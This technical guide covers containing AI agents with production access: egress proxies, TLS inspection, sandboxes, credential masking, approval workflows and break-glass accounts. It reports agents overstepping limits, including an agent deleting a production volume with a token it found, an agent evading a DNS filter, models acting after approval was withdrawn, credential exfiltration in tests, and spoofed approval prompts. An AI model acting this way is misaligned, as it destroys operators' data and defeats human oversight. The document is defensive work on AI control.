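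Rules about domain names are easier to maintain than rules about addresses. In an example from Cilium's *Locking Down External Access with DNS-Based Policies*, a program can reach `api.github.com`, but its connection to `support.github.com` times out. Cilium reads the answers to the program's DNS lookups and allows the addresses they contain, so a domain rule has all the limitations of an address rule. The component that reads the answers also has to keep running, and the company has to trust the DNS server, because a malicious one could add addresses to the allowed list. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent had got past a DNS filter.

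The next level is the HTTP request. According to Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies*, rules can match its path, method, host and headers. A request that breaks the rules gets an "access denied" reply instead of failing silently. Such rules work well for an API that gives each operation its own method and path. If Railway deleted volumes through a request such as `DELETE /volumes/17`, the shop could refuse the DELETE method and still allow domain changes.

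Christodorescu and colleagues favour this level for agents that operate a web browser. The effect of a click depends on the page, so a rule about clicks and keystrokes would make little sense. But the browser has to send an HTTP request, which describes the action more clearly than the click does. On a GraphQL API, most of that description is in the request body. They cite ceLLMate, a research system that applies its rules to these requests with help from the website's developers.

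If one Cilium rule allows only certain HTTP requests to a port and a similar rule allows all traffic to that port, the HTTP restrictions have no effect. An engineer who adds the broader rule to fix an unrelated fault may not notice that it has removed them.

Cilium's HTTP rules have no field for the request body, so the shop would need another program to read it, such as a policy gateway that checks each tool call. That program has to parse GraphQL properly. GraphQL uses "query" for operations that read and "mutation" for operations that change something, but requests carry both in a field named `query`. In the published request, that field contains `mutation { volumeDelete(...) }`, so a filter that only looked for the word "query" would have classified the deletion as a read.

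Railway has no read-only tokens, but a proxy could limit an agent to reading by parsing each request body and forwarding only GraphQL queries. Some queries might still return secrets. To let the agent manage domains as well, the shop could add the few mutations needed to an allowlist by name. It would have to update the list when Railway changed its API, and the proxy would have to hold each request until it had read the whole body.

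HTTP rules can't limit what the agent does if it connects straight to a database, because databases use their own protocols. The proxy would detect only a connection to the database's port, whether the agent was reading one order or deleting them all. The shop would do better to give the agent a read-only database account.

### Reading an encrypted request

HTTPS encrypts the method, path, headers and body. A proxy that merely relays the connection can check the domain and nothing finer. To read more, it has to end the agent's TLS connection itself and open a second one to Railway. Cilium explains the procedure, which for the shop would be:

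1. The shop creates a certificate authority of its own.
2. With that authority, it issues a certificate for `backboard.railway.app` and gives the certificate and its private key to the proxy.
3. It installs the authority's certificate in the agent's pod, so that the agent accepts the proxy as Railway.
4. It gives the proxy a list of public certificate authorities, so that the proxy can verify the real Railway on the second connection.

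The shop is deliberately carrying out the kind of impersonation that TLS exists to prevent. Java programs and Amazon's command-line tool can keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so step 3 may need repeating for each. The certificates in Cilium's example last 360 days, so a company that inspected traffic to 20 services would have to replace 20 certificates every year. If it forgot one, its agents would lose access to that service.

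The larger drawback is that the company has to trust the proxy, which can now read every token and customer record the agent sends. Cilium warns that anyone with the private keys can inspect the traffic, and advises storing them where ordinary programs in the cluster can't reach them. The certificate authority's own key is even more dangerous, because its holder could impersonate any website to the agent. Cilium doesn't need that key once the certificates exist, so the company can keep it offline. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes a central firewall that does the same job with short-lived certificates from an authority that Google manages.

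Ending the connection at the proxy also breaks mutual TLS between the agent and an outside service, which can then authenticate only the proxy. If 20 agents share the proxy, the service can't tell them apart. The proxy could instead hold a separate certificate and key for each agent, but then anyone who took control of the proxy could act as any of the 20.

A token bound to the agent's certificate stops working too. DPoP proofs and signed requests still work as long as the proxy does not change the signed parts.

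A company can decrypt traffic to some destinations and leave the rest encrypted. Envoy Gateway's *TLS Termination for TCP* describes both modes for Envoy, a popular proxy, which can decrypt a connection or forward the encrypted bytes according to the server name sent at the start. Railway's API accepted a bearer token with no client certificate, so the shop would lose no mutual authentication by decrypting those requests, and its proxy could tell a deletion from a domain change only by doing so. For a bank that identifies its customers by certificate, the shop might pass the connection through and rely on the permissions that the bank offers.

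### Where the proxy runs

A proxy can run as a sidecar in the agent's pod, as a shared proxy for several pods on the agent's node, or as a separate gateway for the whole cluster's outgoing traffic.

| | Sidecar | Shared node proxy | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| How traffic reaches it | Network settings inside the pod | The network plugin redirects it | The agent or its sidecar sends it there |
| How an agent might avoid it | By getting round the pod's settings | By running where the plugin doesn't apply the policy | By connecting directly, if no network rule prevents it |
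| Whose traffic an attacker could read by taking it over | One pod's | That of every inspected pod on the node | That of every agent that uses it |
| What stops if it fails | One agent's outside calls | All inspected calls from the node | All agents' outside calls, unless there is a spare |

The sidecar is the weakest of these against an agent that can run commands, because it shares a pod with the code it is meant to restrict. *Egress Gateways*, a page from an older version of the Istio service mesh's documentation, states that Istio "cannot securely enforce" the use of its gateway. The sidecars send traffic to the gateway, so a program that bypasses its sidecar can connect to outside services directly.

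A NetworkPolicy can't stop the agent from bypassing a sidecar in the same pod, because the policy applies equally to every container in that pod. If it lets the sidecar connect to Railway, it lets the agent do so too. The shop therefore needs an enforcement point in another pod, and a policy that lets the agent's pod connect only to that enforcement point.

Cilium's node proxy runs outside the pod, and the plugin sends traffic to it without the agent's cooperation. In some installations, the proxy runs inside Cilium's main program on the node, so inspected traffic depends on that program staying up.

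A gateway gives the company one place to write rules and read logs. It can also give all the agents a fixed outgoing address. If a provider lets customers restrict tokens to that address, a thief could not use a stolen token from elsewhere. But Istio warns that attackers who took over the gateway, or the software that distributes its rules, could violate any policy. It recommends running that software on separate nodes, restricting access to it and monitoring it more closely than ordinary programs. It also recommends adding a conventional firewall that checks addresses.

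For an agent with production access, a gateway combined with a NetworkPolicy is the best of these arrangements, because nothing inside the agent's pod has to enforce the rules. A node proxy may be enough for a company with only one or two such agents, and could leave it with less to maintain.

### A sandbox on a developer's machine

PocketOS's agent ran in a code editor, where a company has no cluster to enforce its rules. Anthropic's design for Claude Code, its coding agent, applies the same idea to a single computer. Anthropic writes in *How we contain Claude across products* that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

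According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox uses the operating system to confine the shell commands that Claude runs and any programs they start. On Linux, the commands can connect only to a proxy outside the sandbox. On macOS, the system blocks other connections by default. The proxy checks each requested domain against an initially empty list, and the developer normally has to approve a new one. The operating system enforces these limits whatever command the model writes, so saving a request as a script would not get round them.

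Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands inside the boundary could run without individual approval. The company's own figure measures convenience and gives little indication of how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

If PocketOS's agent had run in this sandbox with its default limits, it could still have read the token, because sandboxed commands can read almost every file on the computer unless the developer blocks them. Its request to Railway would have waited for someone to approve the domain. If a developer had already approved the domain for a harmless purpose, the deletion would have gone through, because the proxy checks only the domain and does not decrypt traffic by default. Anthropic also warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that no one has approved, because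 the client supplies the domain name.

The boundary also has openings that the developer controls. The sandbox is off by default, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed unless the settings forbid this. Claude's own file tools and any local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may retry the command outside, and in the most permissive mode the retry needs no approval. An administrator can close several of these openings for a whole company, such as by disabling the retry and locking the list of domains.

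Most database programs ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to an approved host. Anthropic suggests running the necessary command outside the sandbox, where it has the developer's full access. Doing this for a production database removes the network limit from the most dangerous command, which is another reason to give the agent a restricted database account.

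According to InfoQ (2026), a third party's disclosure about Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, showed a limit of domain lists. Approving a domain gives the agent access to every function reachable through it, which in this case included a file storage service. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only the current session's token.

The same check would stop the agent from using stray tokens, such as an administrator's forgotten token that Railway would still accept. The shop's egress proxy would refuse any request to Railway that carried a token other than the agent's own. The proxy has to decrypt the request to make this check.

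### Keeping the credential outside the agent

The agent doesn't need to hold even its own token, because the proxy can add it after the request leaves the sandbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through a user, an attacker or a workaround the model devises. InfoQ describes an Anthropic credential-theft exercise in which Claude sent the data out in 24 of 25 attempts, so the model could not be relied on to refuse.

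Claude Code can mask a credential so that a command reading the token gets a placeholder. The proxy swaps in the real value when the request goes to an approved host. The developer should name the hosts that may receive each token, because otherwise the proxy will insert it in requests to every approved host. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, through a setting that Anthropic still labels experimental. That setting does not filter content, so a masked Railway token would still authorise `volumeDelete`.

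Masking also protects only the credentials that someone has listed. Crane's token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task, and a developer who had forgotten the token would have been unlikely to list that file. Blocking the agent from reading anything outside its project would protect more, as long as the file was also outside the project.

The web version of Claude Code also checks the contents of git operations. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When Claude tries to upload code, the proxy verifies this credential and checks, for example, that the upload changes only the permitted branch (a separate line of versions). It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. A Railway proxy built this way would have checked the operation before adding Crane's token, and could have blocked the deletion of a volume.

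Anthropic can check git uploads because they follow a known format. To do the same for Railway, someone would have to decide which operations each agent may perform and write a check for them. For agents in containers, Anthropic suggests a proxy that restricts domains, adds credentials and logs traffic, but notes that the agent can still send data to any allowed domain.

### The vault experiment

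*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a proxy can keep a credential out of an agent's reach. The paper reports tests of Corvic Security Vault, a product of the researchers' employer, Corvic AI. The vault stores a "connector" for each outside service, consisting mainly of the service's address and credential. Code that an agent runs in Corvic's sandbox receives only the connector's name. When the code calls the registered address, the vault adds the credential as a header.

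On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments with one connector each. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The main tests were these:

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the code use the service? | Ask GitHub which account is signed in, without supplying a credential | GitHub identified the account |
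| Is the credential inside the sandbox? | Search the environment settings, 12 common file locations and the code's own outgoing request | The tests found no credential |
| Does the vault send the credential elsewhere? | Call three services that repeat what they receive, and OpenAI's API | None repeated a credential, and OpenAI's API reported that none had arrived |
| Can the code obtain cloud credentials? | Contact the addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's machines can get them | Both attempts timed out after six seconds |

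All 16 probes, in seven categories, gave the result that Kenney and colleagues had specified beforehand. The successful GitHub call makes the other results more informative, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

The FRED connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header, and FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they were secure, so the failure did not affect the 16 out of 16 result. However, GitHub is the only service for which they showed that the vault could both hide a credential and use it.

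They acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They tested their own product in their own account on the platform, and nobody independent has repeated the work. They chose the probes deliberately, so the pass rate can't be used to estimate how often the vault would fail. Even with randomly sampled probes, 16 passes and no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 17%, by the same calculation as for the 300 test runs. They did not test what happens when a service redirects a request to another address. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts stored credentials or keeps customers separate.

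The probes also did not test an agent under attack. Kenney and colleagues consider a prompt injection benchmark the most valuable next test. Every call to an outside service was read-only, so the experiments could not show whether the vault would have helped against a destructive request.

Kenney and colleagues' own risk scores suggest that the vault would have helped little. They rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, before and after adding the vault. The score for pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and for prompt injection from 25 to 12. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning behind the last one is sound, because hiding a token does not reduce what its holder can do with it. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend narrower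 tokens, a separate check on each request's method, path and contents, and human approval for deletions and changes to production.

If PocketOS had put Crane's token in a vault that checked only each request's destination, and had given its agent a Railway connector, the agent could not have read the token and would not have needed to search for one. But it could still have sent `volumeDelete` to Railway's usual address, and the vault would have added the token to the request.

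## When a person must approve, and how long access should last

A token that permits only one dangerous operation still permits it at any time, even months after the task that needed it has ended. Just-in-time access avoids this, and usually involves a person who decides whether each task justifies the permission.

Suppose the shop's checkout stops working at ten past two in the morning. An agent with read-only access finds that a sales report has got stuck in session 4182 of the production order database and is blocking new orders. Ending that session would let orders through again, but the agent has no permission to end sessions, so it has to ask for approval.

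### One repair, from request to record

| Step | Who or what performs it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent | It asks the access service to end session 4182 and gives a reason |
| Screening | The policy engine | It refuses requests that nobody may grant, and picks an approver for the rest |
| Approval | Maria, who is on call | She reads the exact operation on her phone and accepts or refuses it |
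| Credential | The credential service | It gives the gateway a token for that operation |
| Action | The gateway | It compares the agent's call with the approval and sends it to the database |
| Expiry | The credential service and the gateway | The token stops working after one use or 20 minutes, whichever comes first |
| Record | The access service and the gateway | They write the request, approver, call and result to a log that the agent cannot change |

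The agent must not be able to approve its own request, because whatever led it to choose the wrong session could also lead it to approve that choice. An agent on Maria's laptop might bypass her approval by clicking the button in her browser, reading a confirmation code in her email, or editing the settings that determine which requests need approval. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) therefore requires a channel that the agent "can neither draw to, overlay, nor auto-answer". A separate phone that asks for a fingerprint comes close to meeting this requirement. If Maria does not respond, the access service should treat the request as refused and ask the next engineer on the rota.

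### What the approval has to specify

"Fix the order database" is too vague to approve. Course slides from UT Austin give a better model, in which an agent wants to publish a make-up quiz. The approval names the course, quiz and student, the opening and closing times, and a hash of the questions. It is valid only if the quiz is unpublished and nobody has attempted it. For the stuck report, the equivalent might be:

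```json
{
  "operation": "end_session",
  "target": "production/orders-db",
  "session": 4182,
  "preconditions": {
    "owner": "sales-report",
    "started": "2026-12-02T01:12:00Z"
  },
  "expires": "2026-12-02T02:32:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The preconditions are there because databases reuse session numbers. If the report finishes while Maria is reading, number 4182 could pass to a payment job, and the call she approved would end the payment job instead. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and proposes a trial run of risky actions so that the person approves the effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example from accounting, in which an approval to pay invoice 4711 no longer authorises the payment once the company blocks the vendor.

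The one-use limit has to hold even when the agent retries. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a design in which issuing a permission uses up the person's signed confirmation, and an exact retry returns the original permission.

Real products have left these details out. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 security advisories, all for faults since fixed, from three agent products: Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Four of them show the range:

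| Product | What the person approved | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The same script after a rewrite |
| OpenClaw | A command in one directory | The same command in another directory |
| Cursor | A command on the screen | That command with hidden arguments |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | The newest code on a branch of the same name |

In 12 of the 17 advisories, the product ran something the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the counts are weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere.

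### What the approver sees

Many coding agents write the description that appears in their own approval box. An attacker who has taken control of the agent can therefore describe one action and run another. In Weng's example, the box shows "Apply the recommended editor settings" while the command downloads and runs a program from the internet. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated this kind of attack in 2025. According to Weng, the vendors Checkmarx informed considered the attack outside the threats they defend against.

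Weng's remedy is a separate program that intercepts the real action, works out its effects and shows them to the person. The program keeps a hash of the approved action and blocks any action that does not match it.

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections of commands. The first contains 1,330 ways to abuse ordinary Unix tools. The prototype flagged 90% of these and let the other 10% through without a prompt, all of which used tools on its trusted list. But it identified a specific danger in only 405 of the flagged commands. It flagged the other 792 because it could not tell what they would do. The second collection contains 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype could not inspect 87% of them. A longer list of trusted tools would mean fewer prompts but more missed attacks.

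The prototype also refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval. This confirms that the hash comparison works, but it is a very small test. Weng assumed that the agent had no other way to act and that the approval channel was secure, but did not build either safeguard. No one tested whether people understand the descriptions.

An access service for production systems can avoid much of the difficulty with unreadable commands by accepting a dozen defined operations instead of shell commands, which can do almost anything. The service can describe each operation exactly. It can also look up the facts Maria needs: session 4182 belongs to `sales-report`, has run for 58 minutes and has changed no data.

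### Checking again when the change takes effect

Maria might withdraw her approval while the agent is still preparing its call. Santos-Grueiro proposes checking permission at the moment of commit, when the change becomes permanent. For the stuck report, the check would cover five conditions:

- Maria's approval is still in force.
- The facts behind it still hold, so session 4182 still belongs to the report.
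- Any step that had to come first has finished.
- The call matches the approved operation exactly.
- Nobody has cancelled the task.

All five have to hold for the same approval. Suppose one person approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second person approves the change for version 8 but then withdraws that approval. A program that checks each condition separately might find that the first approval is still in force and that the second matches the current version. Both checks would pass, even though no approval still in force covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro found this fault only in constructed cases.

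The system that makes the change must check the approval and write the change in a single step, because something could change between the two. If approvals are stored in another service, that service can issue a single-use reservation that lasts perhaps a second. The database uses up the reservation when it writes, but it can't detect whether the approver has changed their mind during that second.

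Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice a withdrawn approval or another relevant change for themselves. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the experiment altered one of these. The table shows how many of 36 runs ended in an unauthorised change when nothing checked permission at commit:

| Model | No signal | A notice of the change | A tool for checking status |
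|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter blocked the other runs. With no signal, an agent could not have detected some of the changes, such as a withdrawn approval. But GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of the 14 cases where its ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, and Sonnet did so in 9. The three stronger models obeyed almost every notice, so companies should send notices, but they can't rely on them alone because an approval can lapse after the agent last checks.

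In another test, the three stronger models fixed bugs and published the code after losing approval for production. Without a check on the approval, they published to production in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. With the check, they never published to production, and in 11 of the 12 runs they instead published to staging, which had its own approval and was the fallback named in their instructions.

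The check's perfect record partly follows from the experiment's design, which scored the results by the same rule the check enforced. The check let all 12 properly approved publications through, which is more informative. In a separate timing test, checking permission and making the change together took about 50 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's program was less than a millisecond slower on average than a more direct one that enforced the same policy.

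Permissions tied to a record's version become invalid more often in a busy system. When 16 workers held permissions for the same version of one record, the first write changed the version and voided the other 15 permissions. An approval should therefore depend on the facts relevant to it, such as who owns the session, and not on the state of the whole database.

Expiry leaves a similar gap, because the gateway may accept a call at 2:31 that has not taken effect when the grant ends at 2:32. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) cites work on temporary permissions which concludes that such a call needs another check immediately before it takes effect, unless the system controls whether the call takes effect before or after the grant expires.

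### Twenty minutes against nine seconds

An agent with standing access has it for all 168 hours of the week. If the agent instead needs only three 20-minute grants a week, it has access for one hour, and a stolen credential tried at a random moment would have a 1 in 168 chance (about 0.6%) of working.

The benefit of short-lived access shrinks as a company adds agents. If 50 agents each have access for one hour a week, at independent times, the chance that none has access at a given moment is (167/168)^50, or about 74%. At least one agent can change production about a quarter of the time.

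An agent's own mistakes are also concentrated in the time it is working, which is when the grant is open. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 20-minute grant is long enough for 133 such deletions.

Expiry would still have helped PocketOS if Crane's token had stopped working after he finished with his domains, because the token the agent found in the file would have been useless. But if a grant with the same powers had been active that afternoon, how long it lasted would have made no difference.

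Shortening the grant from 20 minutes to 10 halves the exposure but makes access more likely to expire during a repair. Limiting the number of calls reduces exposure more, because an agent that makes a call every six seconds can make 200 in 20 minutes, while Maria's approval covers only one.

### How often people approve without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rates don't prove that people approved them without reading. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to danger.

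An experiment by Anthropic supports NIST's warning about people who click "allow" without reading. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and at one point replaced the text of a routine permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing at stake in someone else's test environment, so engineers might take more care with their own production systems. The study also comes from a company explaining why it was about to stop showing most of these prompts by default.

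Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding product start with permission checks switched off, and that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version have written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how often companies skip human review of production changes.

Developers have tried replacing approval prompts with sandboxes, which eliminated most of the prompts for Anthropic's own staff. They have also tried auto mode, in which a second model judges the actions that fixed rules have not already settled. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return, so neither can lead it to approve an action. It is meant to block behaviours such as searching files for another token after a login error, which is much like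 what PocketOS's agent did.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It would have allowed only six of the 143 that testers refused. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

The classifier did less well in an earlier test on 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, where it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch. But the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls.

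OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, in which a separate agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who reviews the requests but not the sandbox's limits. OpenAI tests the feature's safety partly on invented cases, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. Codex also stops a run after repeated refusals, in case the coding agent is trying different wordings to get a request approved.

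Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, even though people in one study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The participants in that study had to spot one bad prompt among dozens of routine ones. An engineer who receives a single, clearly described request to change a live database would probably do better, as long as such requests stay rare, but nobody has published a figure for that task.

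### Which actions to put in front of a person

A review is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, justifies the reviewer's time. That harm is the chance that the action is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer notices, multiplied by the damage a wrong action would do. The damage depends on whether the company can undo the action and how much it affects. Reviewers become less likely to notice a wrong action as they review more.

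Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of those. If a mistaken restart in staging costs $50, reviewing each restart saves 2.5 cents on average, which is less than the reviewer's time is worth. If a mistaken, irreversible change to production could cost $500,000, each review saves $250. But if the same person also approves every restart and catches only 5% of mistakes as a result, the saving from reviewing each irreversible change falls to $25.

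For the shop, this might lead to the following rules:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Frequency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a service's logs | Nothing to undo, unless they contain secrets | One service | Hundreds a day | Allow |
| Restart a service in staging | Mostly | Staging | Several a day | Allow, up to a limit per hour |
| Delete snapshots past their retention date | No | Small each time | Nightly | A person approves the rule and a maximum number |
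| End a production database session | Its unfinished work is lost | One job | A few a week | A person approves each one |
| Email every customer | No | All customers | Monthly | A person approves the text and the recipients |
| Delete the order database and its backups | No | The whole business | Almost never | Refuse any request from an agent |

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying approval rules in a fixed order. The system first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. If many actions still need review, the company should make them safer before asking reviewers to work faster. Soft deletion, for instance, lets the company undo an otherwise irreversible deletion for two days.

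The remaining calls can be few. Somarouthu's incident agent did more than read information in 3.1% of its calls. At that rate, an agent that made 200 calls a day might need approval for about six of them.

A person who approves actions one at a time can miss their combined effect, just as a policy check can. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a ledger that tracks earlier steps and shows the approver what the next action would do in combination with them. If Maria had already approved the deletion of eleven snapshots one by one, the request to delete the twelfth could first show that none would remain. The paper reports that the monitor behind the ledger sharply reduced unsafe effects when it could block actions.

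A company can also avoid asking for the same approval twice. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which parts of an approval depend on which facts. If a user has approved flights for two passengers and changes one passenger's date, the system asks again only about that passenger. If the new fare is $120 and the user's limit was $100, it shows the $20 difference and asks for a new limit. It does not let the user override a business rule. Similarly, if a person has approved a repair to two servers and one of them then changes, a production agent could ask again only about that server.

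### When approval has to wait

Just-in-time access relies on several systems working at once. If the login, access, credential and messaging services each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four work together 99.6% of the time, so approvals would be unavailable for about 35 hours a year. Those hours are likely to include serious outages, because a fault that stops the shop may also stop its login service, and nobody could then approve its repair.

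Companies therefore keep a way to bypass the approval system, often called break-glass access. The shop might use an administrator account that does not depend on the normal login service. Two engineers each keep a physical security key for the account, and either can act alone because waiting for the other could prolong the outage.

Because nobody approves emergency access beforehand, the controls have to work during and after the emergency. Opening the account should immediately alert people outside the on-call team, and everything done with it should be recorded in a log that the user cannot edit. Access should end after an hour or two unless somebody renews it. The next working day, a colleague should compare the log with the stated emergency, and the shop should replace any password or token that the engineer used. The shop should also rehearse the procedure, since an account that nobody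 has tried for two years may not work.

An agent should not be able to open this account. A customer could falsely claim in a support ticket that the whole site is down, and an agent that acted on the claim would gain the widest permissions the shop has. The agent can still help by finding the fault and preparing the exact command, or by running a repair that engineers have approved in advance.

Emergency access can also become routine. If engineers open the emergency account every week because normal approval takes 40 minutes, the company has standing administrator access again. It is better to add another approver or approve common repairs in advance. The emergency credential also has to stay off any machine where an agent can read files. Otherwise an agent could find it, as PocketOS's agent found a token.
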